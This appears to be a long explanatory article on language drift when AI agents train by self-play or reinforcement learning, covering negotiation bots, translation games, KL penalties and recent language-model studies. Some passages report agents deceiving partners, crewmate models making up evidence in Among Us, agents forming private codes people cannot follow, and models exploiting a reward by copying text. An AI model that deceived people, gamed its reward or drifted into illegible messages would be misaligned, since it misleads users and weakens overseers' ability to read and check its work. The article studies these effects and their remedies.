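The researchers then cut the questioning bot's vocabulary to three symbols, one for each attribute, and the answering bot's to 12, one for each possible value. The bots could now have developed a word-like code, but they found a different one. The questioning bot used its first symbol to indicate the whole pair of attributes, so its second question was redundant. The answering bot combined its two symbols to pick out one of the 16 possible answers, and neither symbol had a consistent meaning by itself. The bots were 38.5% accurate on new objects.

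Finally, they limited the answering bot to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. It could no longer tell the first question from the second, so each symbol had to mean the same thing in both rounds. One question symbol then meant "shape", and a particular answer to it always meant "square". Accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4%.

The last experiment changed the vocabulary and the memory together, so it does not show which mattered more. It also tested the bots on only about 13 new objects. In all three experiments, though, the bots reached 100% on the training objects, so the reward did not favor the compositional code. That code emerged only when the restrictions ruled out most of the alternatives. Agents that write in English can choose from tens of thousands of word pieces and usually remember the conversation, so they could develop many other codes. A person would need a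 dictionary to understand even the compositional code.

### Why several tasks can hold a meaning in place

Human words have to serve many purposes at once, and Jacob and colleagues asked whether this helps keep the words' meanings stable. They began with the game of triangles and buttons, where they could work out exactly when meanings swap.

Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the message that is correct in English, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor does what the message literally says. The pair's expected score is

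$$S=\theta_I\theta_E+(1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E).$$

The first term covers rounds in which both follow English. The second covers rounds in which both depart from it and the two errors cancel. Reinforcement learning moves each probability in the direction that raises the score, at a rate given by the slopes

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta_I}=2\theta_E-1,\qquad\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta_E}=2\theta_I-1.$$

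Each agent therefore moves towards English if its partner follows English more than half the time, and away from it otherwise. Jacob and colleagues prove that if $\theta_I+\theta_E$ starts below 1, the pair ends up with the swapped code.

Suppose the executor has learned from people and obeys messages 70% of the time, while a new instructor picks the right message only 20% of the time. The instructor's slope is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, so it moves towards English. The executor's slope is 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, so it moves away from English faster than the instructor approaches. Once the executor obeys less than half the time, the instructor also starts moving away from English, and the two agents settle on the swapped code. If the instructor had started at 40%, the two probabilities would have summed to 1.1 and the agents would have settled on English.

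We can add a second task with the buttons reversed, so that a triangle calls for blue. It has its own instructor but shares the executor. Both instructors start by sending "push red" for a triangle 20% of the time, so the first instructor is usually wrong and the second is usually right. The first instructor's messages train the executor away from English, and the second's counteract this equally strongly. The executor keeps taking messages literally 70% of the time while the instructors learn what it responds to. As they improve, both tasks begin to reward it for taking messages literally, and the rate rises to 100%.

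The proof covers any starting point at which the executor obeys more than half the time and the instructors start out alike. The second task keeps the agents from drifting into a fully swapped code, but such a code would still score 100% on both tasks. The result also relies on very simple agents and on two tasks that are exact opposites, so Jacob and colleagues then tested the idea in a richer game.

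In MiniRTS, a strategy game, players build units such as archers, cavalry and dragons to destroy an opponent's base. An instructor picks one of 500 common commands written by people, and an executor controls the units. Because the sentences are fixed, their grammar cannot drift, but the executor's response to them can. Both agents first imitated human players and then practised together with a reward for winning. Some executors practised under one set of rules, and others under three sets that differed in how effective each unit was against the others. Each of the three sets had its own instructor.

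The researchers looked for drift by pairing the executors with instructors they had not trained with. One of these instructors had only imitated people, so it used commands the way people do. The others had learned under different rules. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Instructor | Executor trained on one rule set | One rule set, three times the practice | Three rule sets |
|---|---|---|---|
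| The executor's own | 65.7 | 86.9 | 76.5 |
| Imitates people | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
| Trained under rules D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained under rules E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| Trained under rules F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

The executor trained on three rule sets did better with every unfamiliar instructor. Much of its lead over the executor in the first column may come from extra practice, since it played the same number of games under each rule set and so three times as many in total. The executor in the middle column is a fairer comparison because it had extra practice on one rule set. With its own instructor, it was clearly stronger than the executor trained on three, 86.9% to 76.5%, but with the instructor that imitated people, it finished slightly behind. Some of the fall in both columns must come from the imitating instructor's weaker strategy, but the larger fall in the middle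 column suggests that more of that executor's skill depended on private meanings.

Jacob and colleagues also checked what executors built when told to build a particular unit. They summed the probability of building the wrong unit across all unit types. The total was 2.98 after training on one rule set and 1.98 after training on three, a reduction of about a third. They give no figure for the executor before reinforcement learning, so some of these errors may have been there from the start.

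Some meanings shifted more than others. Executors tended to build spearmen when told to build swordmen, and the researchers think this is because spearmen were slightly stronger under the original rules. An executor that misread the command won more often, so the reward favoured this particular change of meaning rather than just permitting it. The instructor could have improved the strategy by asking for spearmen, but the executor's misreading earned the same reward.

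### Fluency scores and unfamiliar partners

Most research on drift relies on automatic scores, according to the review *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023). Common ones are the probability of a message under a language model and BLEU, which counts the word sequences a message shares with a reference text. These scores catch broken grammar and some changes of meaning. In the picture game, though, two speakers had similar fluency scores, −10.7 and −10.0, but people understood one 69% of the time and the other 86%. A speaker that picks among human-written captions will look fluent even if it uses them with private meanings.

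Lazaridou and colleagues estimate pragmatic drift as the agent listener's success rate minus that of human listeners. This measure is rough because it also depends on how good each listener is at the game. The difference was minus four points when reward could change only the speaker's choice of caption, meaning that human listeners succeeded more often than the agent listener.

Human tests are expensive, so the researchers also tried replacing the human listeners with an agent that had learned from well-chosen human captions and had not been used to train the speakers. Its success rate was within two points of people's for five of the seven reward-trained speakers that started from the captioning model. The largest difference was eight points.

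Such a listener is informative only as long as the speaker has not trained with it. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) trained speakers to describe coloured shapes to a frozen listener, so only the speaker could adapt. With a vocabulary of about 51,000 word pieces, a speaker succeeded 98% of the time with this listener, and 94% on new pictures. With a second listener, trained separately on the same kind of data, it succeeded 37% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Testing only on new pictures with the first listener would have missed this failure. Only about 1% of the speaker's words came from the vocabulary of shapes and colours. The frozen listener had been confidently interpreting strings unlike anything in its training, and the speaker had learned which strings produced the right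 choice.

The same check works for habits that involve no words. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents by self-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on each other's hints. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, and 2.52 when paired with one another. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

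Hu and colleagues treat such cross-play as a first test that is easy to run, because agents that cannot work with each other are unlikely to work with people. Passing it is weaker evidence that an agent will work with people. For a trial with 20 members of a board game club, they chose a self-play agent that had averaged 20.99 with partners from other training runs of the same method, but it averaged 9.15 with the club members. The same people averaged 15.75 with an agent trained to avoid arbitrary colour conventions, so their inexperience does not explain the low score.

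## Which training methods keep agents' language human?

Every remedy for language drift fixes something that self-play would otherwise change, and whatever it leaves free can still drift. Researchers training negotiation bots in 2017 mainly froze the bot's partner. Others have fixed a judge that scores the messages, a set of human examples, or the part of the agent that writes sentences. A KL penalty keeps the agent close to a fixed anchor policy.

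### Scoring the messages in a translation game

Lee and colleagues built a game in which a sender translates a French picture caption into English, and a receiver, which sees only the English, translates it into German. Both had learned to translate from transcripts of talks. In the game, the sender's reward is the log-probability that the receiver gives to the correct German caption. The receiver keeps learning too, so it can adapt to whatever the sender writes. Neither agent needs the human English caption, so Lee and colleagues could use it to check every message.

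The researchers then added two scores to the sender's reward. A language model scored how plausible the message was as English, and a program that matches captions to pictures scored how well the message fitted the picture that the French caption described. Rewarding the match with the picture is called grounding.

The table gives BLEU scores from 0 to 100, with higher scores for closer matches. The ranges cover language models trained on different texts.

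| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Sender frozen, receiver learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| German and grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| German and language model | 21.63–25.05 | 26.88–27.67 |
| German, language model and grounding | 23.65–26.24 | 27.82–28.08 |

Rewarding only the German raised its score by 8 points and cut the English score by more than half. A caption about an old man in a black jacket became "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by the word "table" seven more times. One pair of agents used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child", although nothing in their training data connected the two words. The drift might have looked even worse if the researchers had not capped message length, since messages otherwise grew very long.

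The language model restored most of the English, but it led the sender to use common words over informative ones. The sender wrote "a old man in a jacket", which omits the colour, and adding grounding restored "black". On a separate set of sentences, the sender reproduced 32% of the adjectives in the human English after training on German alone, 21% with the language model, and 33% with both the language model and grounding. Grounding alone improved the English score only slightly, because a picture doesn't show whether a sentence is grammatical.

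Every version that used a judge to keep the English intact did better at German than the version without one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judges help by narrowing the range of codes the agents have to search. A frozen sender kept its English perfectly but did worse at German than any sender that could learn.

However, a judge prevents drift only in the qualities it scores. A sentence can be fluent and fit the picture but still carry a private meaning, as "Mike has a hat" did in the picture game. Grounding also requires something visible, so it can't be used to check whether a negotiator's offer is final.

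### Human examples before and during self-play

The 2017 researchers also kept training their bots on human dialogues between rounds of reinforcement learning. In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020), Lowe, Gupta and colleagues studied when such examples help most. In one of their two games, a speaker uses an artificial language of 60 words to describe an object with six properties. In the other, the speaker describes a photograph in English and a listener picks it out from ten photographs. The researchers judged each listener by how well it understood the target language rather than its training partner.

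For a fixed number of examples, it was best to use all of them before any self-play. Some researchers had hoped to do the reverse, letting agents invent a language and then teaching them to translate it into a human one. The problem with this order shows up in a small version of the object game with ten values, ten words, and examples that cover only four of the words. If the agents learn those four first, they can use self-play to assign the other six words to the six values that still need names. If self-play comes first, the agents already have a complete private code when they see the examples. Learning the examples overwrites four entries in that code and leaves the rest unchanged, so two words can end up naming one value while another value has no word.

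Lowe and colleagues also started agents from artificial languages that had exactly the same structure as the target and differed only in word meanings and word order. These agents still needed three times as many examples as agents trained on the examples first.

Starting with human examples is not enough, though. In the photograph game, agents that learned from examples and then only played each other did much worse than agents that kept alternating between the two. A round of self-play usually lowered the score on human captions, but the next round of examples raised it again, and the score rose overall. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly. The alternating schedules performed about equally well, and the game's vocabulary had only 100 words, so the study is weak evidence about which schedule would suit a large language model.

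Human examples determine what an agent says in the situations they cover, while self-play determines what it says elsewhere. When Lowe and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents this way, the pairs often disagreed about the same photograph, and agents did slightly better with their own partner than with agents from other pairs. Training one new agent to imitate all 50 pairs gave better results than training a single pair, perhaps because the other pairs' behavior outweighs any habit peculiar to one pair.

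### Seeded iterated learning

Human examples may be scarce, or may have little to do with the task. Lu and colleagues devised a method that uses them only at the start. It adapts iterated learning, a model of how languages gain structure as each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous generation's speech. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a sender and a receiver on human language. These are the students.
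2. Copy both. The copies, called teachers, practise the task together for a while, and both learn from reward.
3. Give the teacher sender a set of situations and record the message it produces for each.
4. Train the student sender briefly to reproduce those messages.
5. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver to do the task with it.
6. Discard the teachers and return to step 2 with the updated students.

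In the translation game, the teachers practiced for 4,000 steps in one cycle, the sender imitated for 200 and the receiver adjusted for 300.

The short imitation phase is meant to filter out the teacher's new private code. A student learns regular patterns from brief training more easily than irregular ones, so it should fail to pick up much of that code. Lu and colleagues checked this with a separate language model. In most cycles, the model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the English of the teacher the student had just copied.

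The first test of seeded iterated learning used a signalling game with 3,125 objects, each with five properties. The agents learned the correct words from ten objects and then practised on 30 more. Before practice, they were right about 65% of the time on the remaining objects. Ordinary self-play improved both task success and correct word use, but success rose further, so the receiver must have been identifying some properties from the wrong words. Seeded iterated learning scored highest on both measures.

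The translation game was a harder test. Lu and colleagues trained their own agents with a different learning algorithm, so the scores below are not directly comparable with those of Lee and colleagues. The mixed versions add training on human translations, at three weights.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.39 | 15.68 |
| Sender frozen | 29.39 | 22.02 |
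| Self-play only | 14.50 | 27.11 |
| Mixed, weight 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 |
| Mixed, weight 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 |
| Mixed, weight 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 |

Seeded iterated learning kept the English score at its starting level and produced the best German. It beat a well-chosen mixture by less than one point in German, and the mixture scored slightly higher in English. The main advantage of seeded iterated learning is that it needs no human examples once the game begins.

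Human judgements were less clear. Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to choose between pairs of English translations. When shown the French sentence, people preferred seeded iterated learning to plain self-play 88% of the time and to the mixture 63% of the time, though the second result could be due to chance. They still preferred the human caption in more than three quarters of comparisons. When they saw only the English, they leaned towards the model from before the game.

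The method has no fixed standard of English to return to, so an error that survives imitation passes to the next generation. The trained sender described a man in a harness climbing a rock wall as "a man that the datawall of the datad". In a picture-matching test, its messages were more fluent than before the game but no more accurate in meaning. The protection also lasts only while the cycles continue. When the researchers stopped them after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went on with ordinary self-play, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept improving.

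### Learning what to say apart from how to say it

In all these methods, reward can change the network that writes the sentences. Another approach prevents reward from changing that network, as the rerankers in the picture game did, and lets the agent learn only strategy.

The bot that He and colleagues trained to choose moves instead of words has three parts. A parser with hand-written rules reduces the partner's sentence to a coarse dialogue act, so that "How about 150?" becomes a proposal with a price of 150. A manager, the only part that reinforcement learning changes, chooses the next act from fewer than ten types. A generator then finds a sentence that a person used for a similar act in a similar context and fills in the new price.

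They also tested this design on bargaining over goods from Craigslist, a classified advertisements website, using 6,682 new human dialogues as training data. On the same five-point scale for human behaviour, people rated other people 4.3. Before reinforcement learning, the bot that chose acts scored 3.3 and a bot that learned word by word scored 3.0. After training for profit, they scored 2.8 and 1.7, the same as in the game with books, hats and balls. Three sentences made up 81.6% of what the word-by-word bot wrote.

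The bot that chose acts also failed to compromise here. It reached a deal in only 22% of its negotiations, compared with 31% for the word-by-word bot and 91% for pairs of people. A hand-written rule worked better here than training with reward. He et al. made the manager that had only imitated people split the difference whenever it named a new price. People rated this version 3.6, and it reached a deal 75% of the time.

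Yarats and Lewis did not use hand-written acts. Their network learns to give each message one of 50 codes, trained to predict how the conversation will continue rather than the message's wording. Messages with the same effect therefore tend to share a code. One code covered both "i want the hat" and a longer sentence that asked for the hat and offered the partner everything else. A second network turns a code into a sentence that suits the conversation, and a third selects the next code. When training for points, the researchers updated only the third network and froze the others.

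The resulting bot repeated a message in 1% of its dialogues, compared with 12% under the 2017 mixture of updates. In negotiations with people, reward training raised its score from 5.42 to 6.26 points, while its language rating fell only slightly, from 3.68 to 3.60 out of 5. The word-by-word bot's language was rated about 3.5, so the separation gave only a small advantage in human ratings.

Freezing the model that writes an agent's messages preserves their grammar but limits the agent to what that model can express. Sentences can still take on private meanings, because the reward determines when the agent uses each one.

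### The KL penalty and its best policy

With a KL penalty, reward can change any part of the agent, but each departure from the anchor policy is penalized. For a single agent facing fixed rewards, the best policy can be worked out exactly.

Let $r(a)$ be the reward for a phrase or message $a$, $\tau(a)$ its probability under the anchor, and $\lambda$ the anchor strength. The agent chooses its policy $\pi$ to maximise

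$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)-\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

Now define a candidate policy that multiplies each anchor probability by $e^{r(a)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\tau(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{r(b)/\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(a)=\lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tau(a)}+\lambda\ln Z$. If we put this into the first equation, the anchor probabilities cancel and leave

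$$J(\pi)=\lambda\ln Z-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ depends only on the anchor, the rewards and $\lambda$, so the agent cannot change it. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the anchor reweighted by $e^{r(a)/\lambda}$.

Suppose the anchor gives an odd phrase a probability of 0.01, and the phrase earns one point more than anything else the agent could say, all of which earns the same. With λ = 1, the phrase's weight grows by a factor of $e\approx 2.72$, and its new probability is

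$$\frac{0.01\times 2.72}{0.01\times 2.72+0.99}\approx 0.03.$$

With λ = 0.2 the factor is $e^5\approx 148$, and the probability rises to about 0.60. With λ = 0.1 the probability exceeds 0.99. As λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the agent goes from almost never using the phrase to nearly always using it, which helps explain why the value of λ matters so much.

The formula also shows how the penalty counters drift. Two phrases that earn equal reward keep the same ratio of probabilities they had under the anchor, so when a private code earns as much as English, the penalty keeps English more likely. But this assumes that rewards are fixed. In self-play, a phrase's reward depends on how the partner has learned to interpret it, so the penalty has to work within a game, as it does in piKL.

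Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a way of updating beliefs. The anchor is the starting belief about what to say, and the reward acts as evidence. They also point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring message, or splits it among messages that tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

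### From melodies to language models

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) was an early use of the penalty with neural networks, applied to music. The researchers trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, kept a frozen copy as the anchor, and then rewarded the network for following rules of music theory. The rules captured only part of what makes a tune good, so they wanted the network to keep what it had learned from real melodies. Listeners found the new melodies significantly more pleasing than the original network's.

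Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues later applied the idea to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), training chatbots on stored conversations with people. They rewarded the bots for asking questions and for signs that the human was enjoying the chat, such as cheerful words, long replies and laughter. Without a penalty, one bot asked a question every turn and filled each message to the 30-token limit with phrases like "where did you say to me?" Bots with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. People rated their fluency between 3.24 and 3.73 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for the bot that asked a question every turn.

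These bots did not train against copies of themselves, so the experiment shows that the penalty limits the effects of a flawed reward but doesn't test it on two agents adapting to each other. The penalised bots drew more positive reactions than the original model, but people did not rate conversations with them any higher. The researchers think the rewards covered only part of what makes a conversation good.

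Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the penalty to large language models the same year, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They asked people to compare texts written by OpenAI's GPT-2, trained a reward model to predict their choices, and then trained GPT-2 to score well with that reward model. In one task, the raters judged only whether a story's continuation was positive and happy, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. The penalty also kept GPT-2's writing close to the kind of text the reward model had been trained on.

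Despite the penalty, their summarisation models, trained on 60,000 human judgements, mostly copied the source text. In summaries of news articles, 98% of sentences came straight from the article, and in summaries of Reddit posts, 71% were copied. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. Raters were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but were given no instructions about copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate and easy to check.

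The original GPT-2 already copied some of the time, so the reward could amplify a habit the anchor already had. For news, Ziegler and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and scaled the reward so that its standard deviation was 1 on the anchor's own samples. Under the best policy, a summary's probability relative to another's would rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, if it scored one standard deviation higher. Training may not get that far. In a test where the researchers could estimate the best policy's reward, their trained models still fell well short of it after two million samples. But an anchor this weak still allows a large increase in any fluent habit that the reward happens to favour.

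The choice of anchor also matters. Lu and colleagues tried a KL penalty in the translation game, but their anchor was a model of English captions that was not given the French sentence. Both the English and the German were worse than with no penalty. They attribute this to the part of the KL term that rewards spreading probability over many messages, since dropping that part improved both scores. An anchor that translated the French would have been a fairer test, because it would have favoured messages that were faithful as well as fluent.

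Researchers can also limit an agent's distance from its anchor without a penalty, by stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen value. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a comparison in which, at the same KL divergence, agents trained with a penalty scored higher than agents stopped early on the reward used in training, but no higher on the true reward it was supposed to represent.

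## Do today's language models drift when they train by self-play?

Large language models train on a vast amount of human text before self-play, whereas the bots of 2017 learned all their English from a few thousand negotiation dialogues. Experiments since 2024 suggest that a large language model can train with copies of itself for a while and still write readable messages. But it can pick up private conventions, and under some training settings its messages turn into nonsense. Researchers have rarely tested the trained models with people.

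### Filtered self-play with GPT-3.5

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) returned to the game of books, hats and balls with GPT-3.5, then the most capable model that outsiders could fine-tune.

They also varied the players' objective. If a player's items are worth $X$ points and the partner's are worth $Y$, the player's reward is $X+wY$. Setting $w=0$ gives the original mixed-motive game. With $w=1$, both players earn the combined total, so the game is cooperative. With $w=-1$, each player earns the difference between their own points and their partner's, so the game is zero-sum.

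Training ran for up to ten rounds. In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that scored above average. They used no KL penalty and, in the main experiments, no human dialogues.

At first, GPT-3.5 reached a deal with itself in only 6.8% of games. It often failed because it invented items or lost track of its own point values. To see whether training also helped in games with people, the researchers collected 1,175 dialogues between different versions of the model and Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid mainly according to the points they earned. In the table, a deal is Pareto-optimal if no other split would give one player more without giving the other less. The scores after training are the highest reported, and the percentages are from the tenth round.

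| Game and measure | With a copy, before and after | With people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-motive: average score | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Mixed-motive: games ending in a deal | 6.8% → 96.4% | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Mixed-motive: Pareto-optimal deals | 2.2% → 46.0% | 8.9% → 49.0% |
| Cooperative: average score | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Cooperative: games ending in a deal | 6.8% → 91.0% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
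| Cooperative: Pareto-optimal deals | 5.8% → 89.6% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

These large gains carried over to games with people, which the 2017 results gave little reason to expect. But the model had mostly learned to follow the rules and finish a game. In the mixed-motive game, the correlation between rounds of training and score with people was 0.29. When the researchers left out games that ended without a deal, the correlation fell to −0.04. So the model reached more deals with people as training went on, but the deals didn't get better.

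A gap between play with copies and play with people also remained, and it was widest in the cooperative game. Liao and colleagues attributed some of it to human error, since people did not always read long messages to the end. The cooperative dialogues had become much longer during training, and the models often listed their exact point values. This habit seems to suit copies, which can easily read long messages, better than people, who find them tiresome.

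The model's average score with people in the cooperative game also peaked before the tenth round, at 11.6 points, and then must have fallen to about 9.6 or lower. A pair that always finds the best split averages 15 points, and the model and its human partners agreed in only 64% of games. With a copy of itself, the model still reached a deal in 91% of games. Some of the drop may be chance, because the researchers had to spread their human dialogues over many versions of the model.

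These two games showed little sign of structural drift. In the mixed-motive game, dialogues became shorter and the model used fewer different words, while in the cooperative game its vocabulary held steady or grew. Liao and colleagues also had GPT-4 look for messages that misstated the player's values, proposed an impossible split or contradicted an agreement. The share of such messages fell from 27% to 6% in the mixed-motive game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one, which they contrast with the deception that Lewis and colleagues reported. But the measure counts both lies and honest mistakes, and GPT-3.5 made many mistakes at the start. It also would not detect a bot demanding worthless items so that it could give them up later.

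### A swapped meaning in the zero-sum game

At the end of a negotiation, each player is supposed to privately enter the items they will take. In the zero-sum version, the trained model learned to enter the items the *other* player should take, an error that resembles the swapped buttons of the signalling game.

Suppose two players divide three books and two hats, and agree that the first takes the books and the second takes the hats. If both are copies of the model and each enters the other's share instead of its own, the entries still add up to the whole collection, so the game counts as a deal. If the second player is a person who correctly enters two hats, the model enters two hats as well, the entries conflict, and there is no deal. The model's rate of agreement with itself rose over training, but it did not improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests about 95% of its games with people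 ended without a deal.

Why did this happen here and not in the other two games? Part of the answer lies in how filtering works. Suppose the researchers keep a fraction $p$ of the dialogues, and the fine-tuned model then produces exactly those dialogues in the same proportions. Each kept dialogue becomes $1/p$ times as probable as before, and all others disappear. The KL divergence of the new policy $\pi'$ from the old policy $\pi$ is therefore

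$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)=\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

If half the dialogues survive, this is 0.69 for a whole conversation, which is small per word. The filter therefore works as a mild anchor to the previous round's model. A string of gibberish that the model would almost never write can at most double in probability in one round. Real fine-tuning doesn't follow this limit exactly, because a model also generalises from the examples, but the limit helps explain why the English was still intact after ten rounds.

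The same arithmetic implies that filtering is weak when few games succeed, because a small $p$ makes whatever the successful games have in common much more likely, including accidents. Liao and colleagues explain the inverted entries this way. The zero-sum goal made the models so aggressive that few games ended in a deal, and in some of those that did, both copies had made the same mistake. The researchers conclude that the method needs a starting model that already succeeds fairly often and in the intended way.

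### What human dialogues added

In another experiment, Liao and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 of the human dialogues from 2017. This alone raised its score with people in the mixed-motive game from 0.7 to 4.8, about as high as it had reached through self-play without human examples. Two rounds of self-play then raised the score to 5.7, and after a third round it was 5.5.

They also tried a similar number of dialogues that GPT-4 wrote by playing with itself. The model then scored 4.2 with people, rose to 5.8 after two rounds and dropped to 3.6 after the third. In that last round, its score with a copy of itself only fell from 5.8 to 5.6, so a developer who looked only at self-play would have missed the drop with people. Both kinds of dialogue led to about the same peak. Human examples may make the gains last longer, but one bad round is weak evidence for that.

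Liao and colleagues offer several guesses about why self-play did much less damage than in 2017. Ten rounds may be too few for a model to overfit to its own habits. Better language models may resist drift. And since a language model learns from the writing of many people, two copies may behave more like different members of a population than like identical agents.

### With and without a KL penalty

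Longer training with reinforcement learning makes a model's language more likely to drift. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models to play a version of the video game Among Us. One of five players is secretly an imposter who tries to kill the other four, the crewmates. When somebody finds a body, the players discuss who did it and vote to eject a suspect.

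The researchers used no human games. They rewarded a crewmate's message by how much it raised the probability that the living crewmates gave to the true imposter. They also kept a KL penalty towards the original language model, which they found needed careful tuning. When its weight was too low, every model they trained with reinforcement learning switched from natural language to random tokens after a few iterations and stopped improving.

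Even so, the penalty did not prevent private conventions. When all the crewmates learned at once, they sometimes learned to write a blank line on their turns. Only the imposter spoke, so the crewmates voted out whoever spoke. This won nearly every game in the first iteration, but it would fail against an imposter who also kept quiet, and the crewmates would eject a human teammate who tried to help by speaking. The researchers used the 2017 remedy of a frozen partner. They stopped one crewmate from learning, so the others could not assume that everyone shared their convention.

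The final crewmates accused suspects and gave evidence in English, and they won twice as often as crewmates trained only to win the game. Like the negotiation bots, they were sometimes dishonest even though they stayed in English, and they made up evidence when that would persuade the others to eject the right player. Their opponents were also programs, including imposters that the researchers had trained against them.

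Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, dropped the KL penalty altogether and trained models on tic-tac-toe, a tiny form of poker and a simple negotiation game. Each model wrote out its reasoning before it made a move. In one version of the training, this reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and the model gave bare answers such as "bet". Its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%.

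The cause was the way Liu and colleagues had measured results, not a private code. One network played both sides, and they had compared its results with a single average. If the player who moves first tends to win, that player's text looks better than average whether or not it is good, and the other player's text looks worse. When they kept a separate average for each seat, the reasoning settled at 1,300 to 1,500 characters. After 400 training steps on all three games, a model with four billion parameters had improved from 34.0% to 44.5% on a set of reasoning tests. Self-play without an anchor therefore need not ruin a model's reasoning, at least over a run of this length, but these tests don't measure whether the text still reads like human language. In the negotiation game, the model trained on all three games won 33.2% of its games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 15.6% before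 training. An ordinary instruction-tuned model won 46.2%.

A related problem appears when the game allows free conversation. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of small model to trade five resources by talking. Its win rate against a fixed Gemini 2.0 model collapsed, even though its training reward rose and its games became longer, which both looked like progress. The copies had come to behave so similarly that nearly every match ended the same way. The model learns from how results differ from the average, so these matches gave it little to learn from. Wang and colleagues then gave extra credit for success in matches with an unusual outcome. With this change, the model won 32% of its negotiations with three outside models, compared with 17% to 21% for other self-play methods.

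Some researchers start training from another model's self-play instead of human text. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a Qwen model first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers point out that DeepSeek-R1 has characteristic wording and tactics, which Qwen might copy. An anchor made from such dialogues would keep an agent close to another model's play rather than to human play.

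In all four of these projects, the test opponents were programs. The buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* moved from naive bargaining to elaborate persuasion during training, but the sellers were simulated. Testing with humans is quite practical. For *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark of language agents, students negotiated with agents through a web page and reached a deal in 92.1% of 89 sessions in one scenario and 92.7% of 55 in another. However, that benchmark compares agents and does not test how self-play changes them.

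Repeated contact between models may not be enough to cause drift. *SCARCE* (2026) followed models such as GLM-5.3 as they negotiated with each other over many rounds of a coding project. The phrasing of their private reasoning barely changed. The share of new words fell from about 50% to about 12%, but this share falls in almost any text as it gets longer. These measurements cover only the private reasoning, not the messages the models sent each other.

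### Reasoning models that train alone

The best-known recent cases of odd language come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and a program checks the answer. This is not self-play, since the model has no partner or opponent. But as in self-play, the reward depends on whether the text works for the model, not on whether a person could follow it.

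The Chinese company DeepSeek reported an early example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Accuracy on a school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Before this training, the model had learned from large amounts of text in both languages.

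The training did include a very weak KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, but the researchers replaced the anchor with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over the 10,400 steps of training. Such a penalty limits how fast a model changes, but not how far it ends up from where it began.

Sullivan and Koller aim to explain such cases. They measure drift as the KL divergence with human language as the first distribution, and they treat the reasoning and the answer as a single output.

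Their proof that rewarding only the answer permits unlimited drift uses a hypothetical model that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, then gives the best answer. As this model is mixed into the original one in a growing proportion, the expected reward never falls, but the probability of any normal reasoning shrinks towards zero, so the divergence grows without limit.

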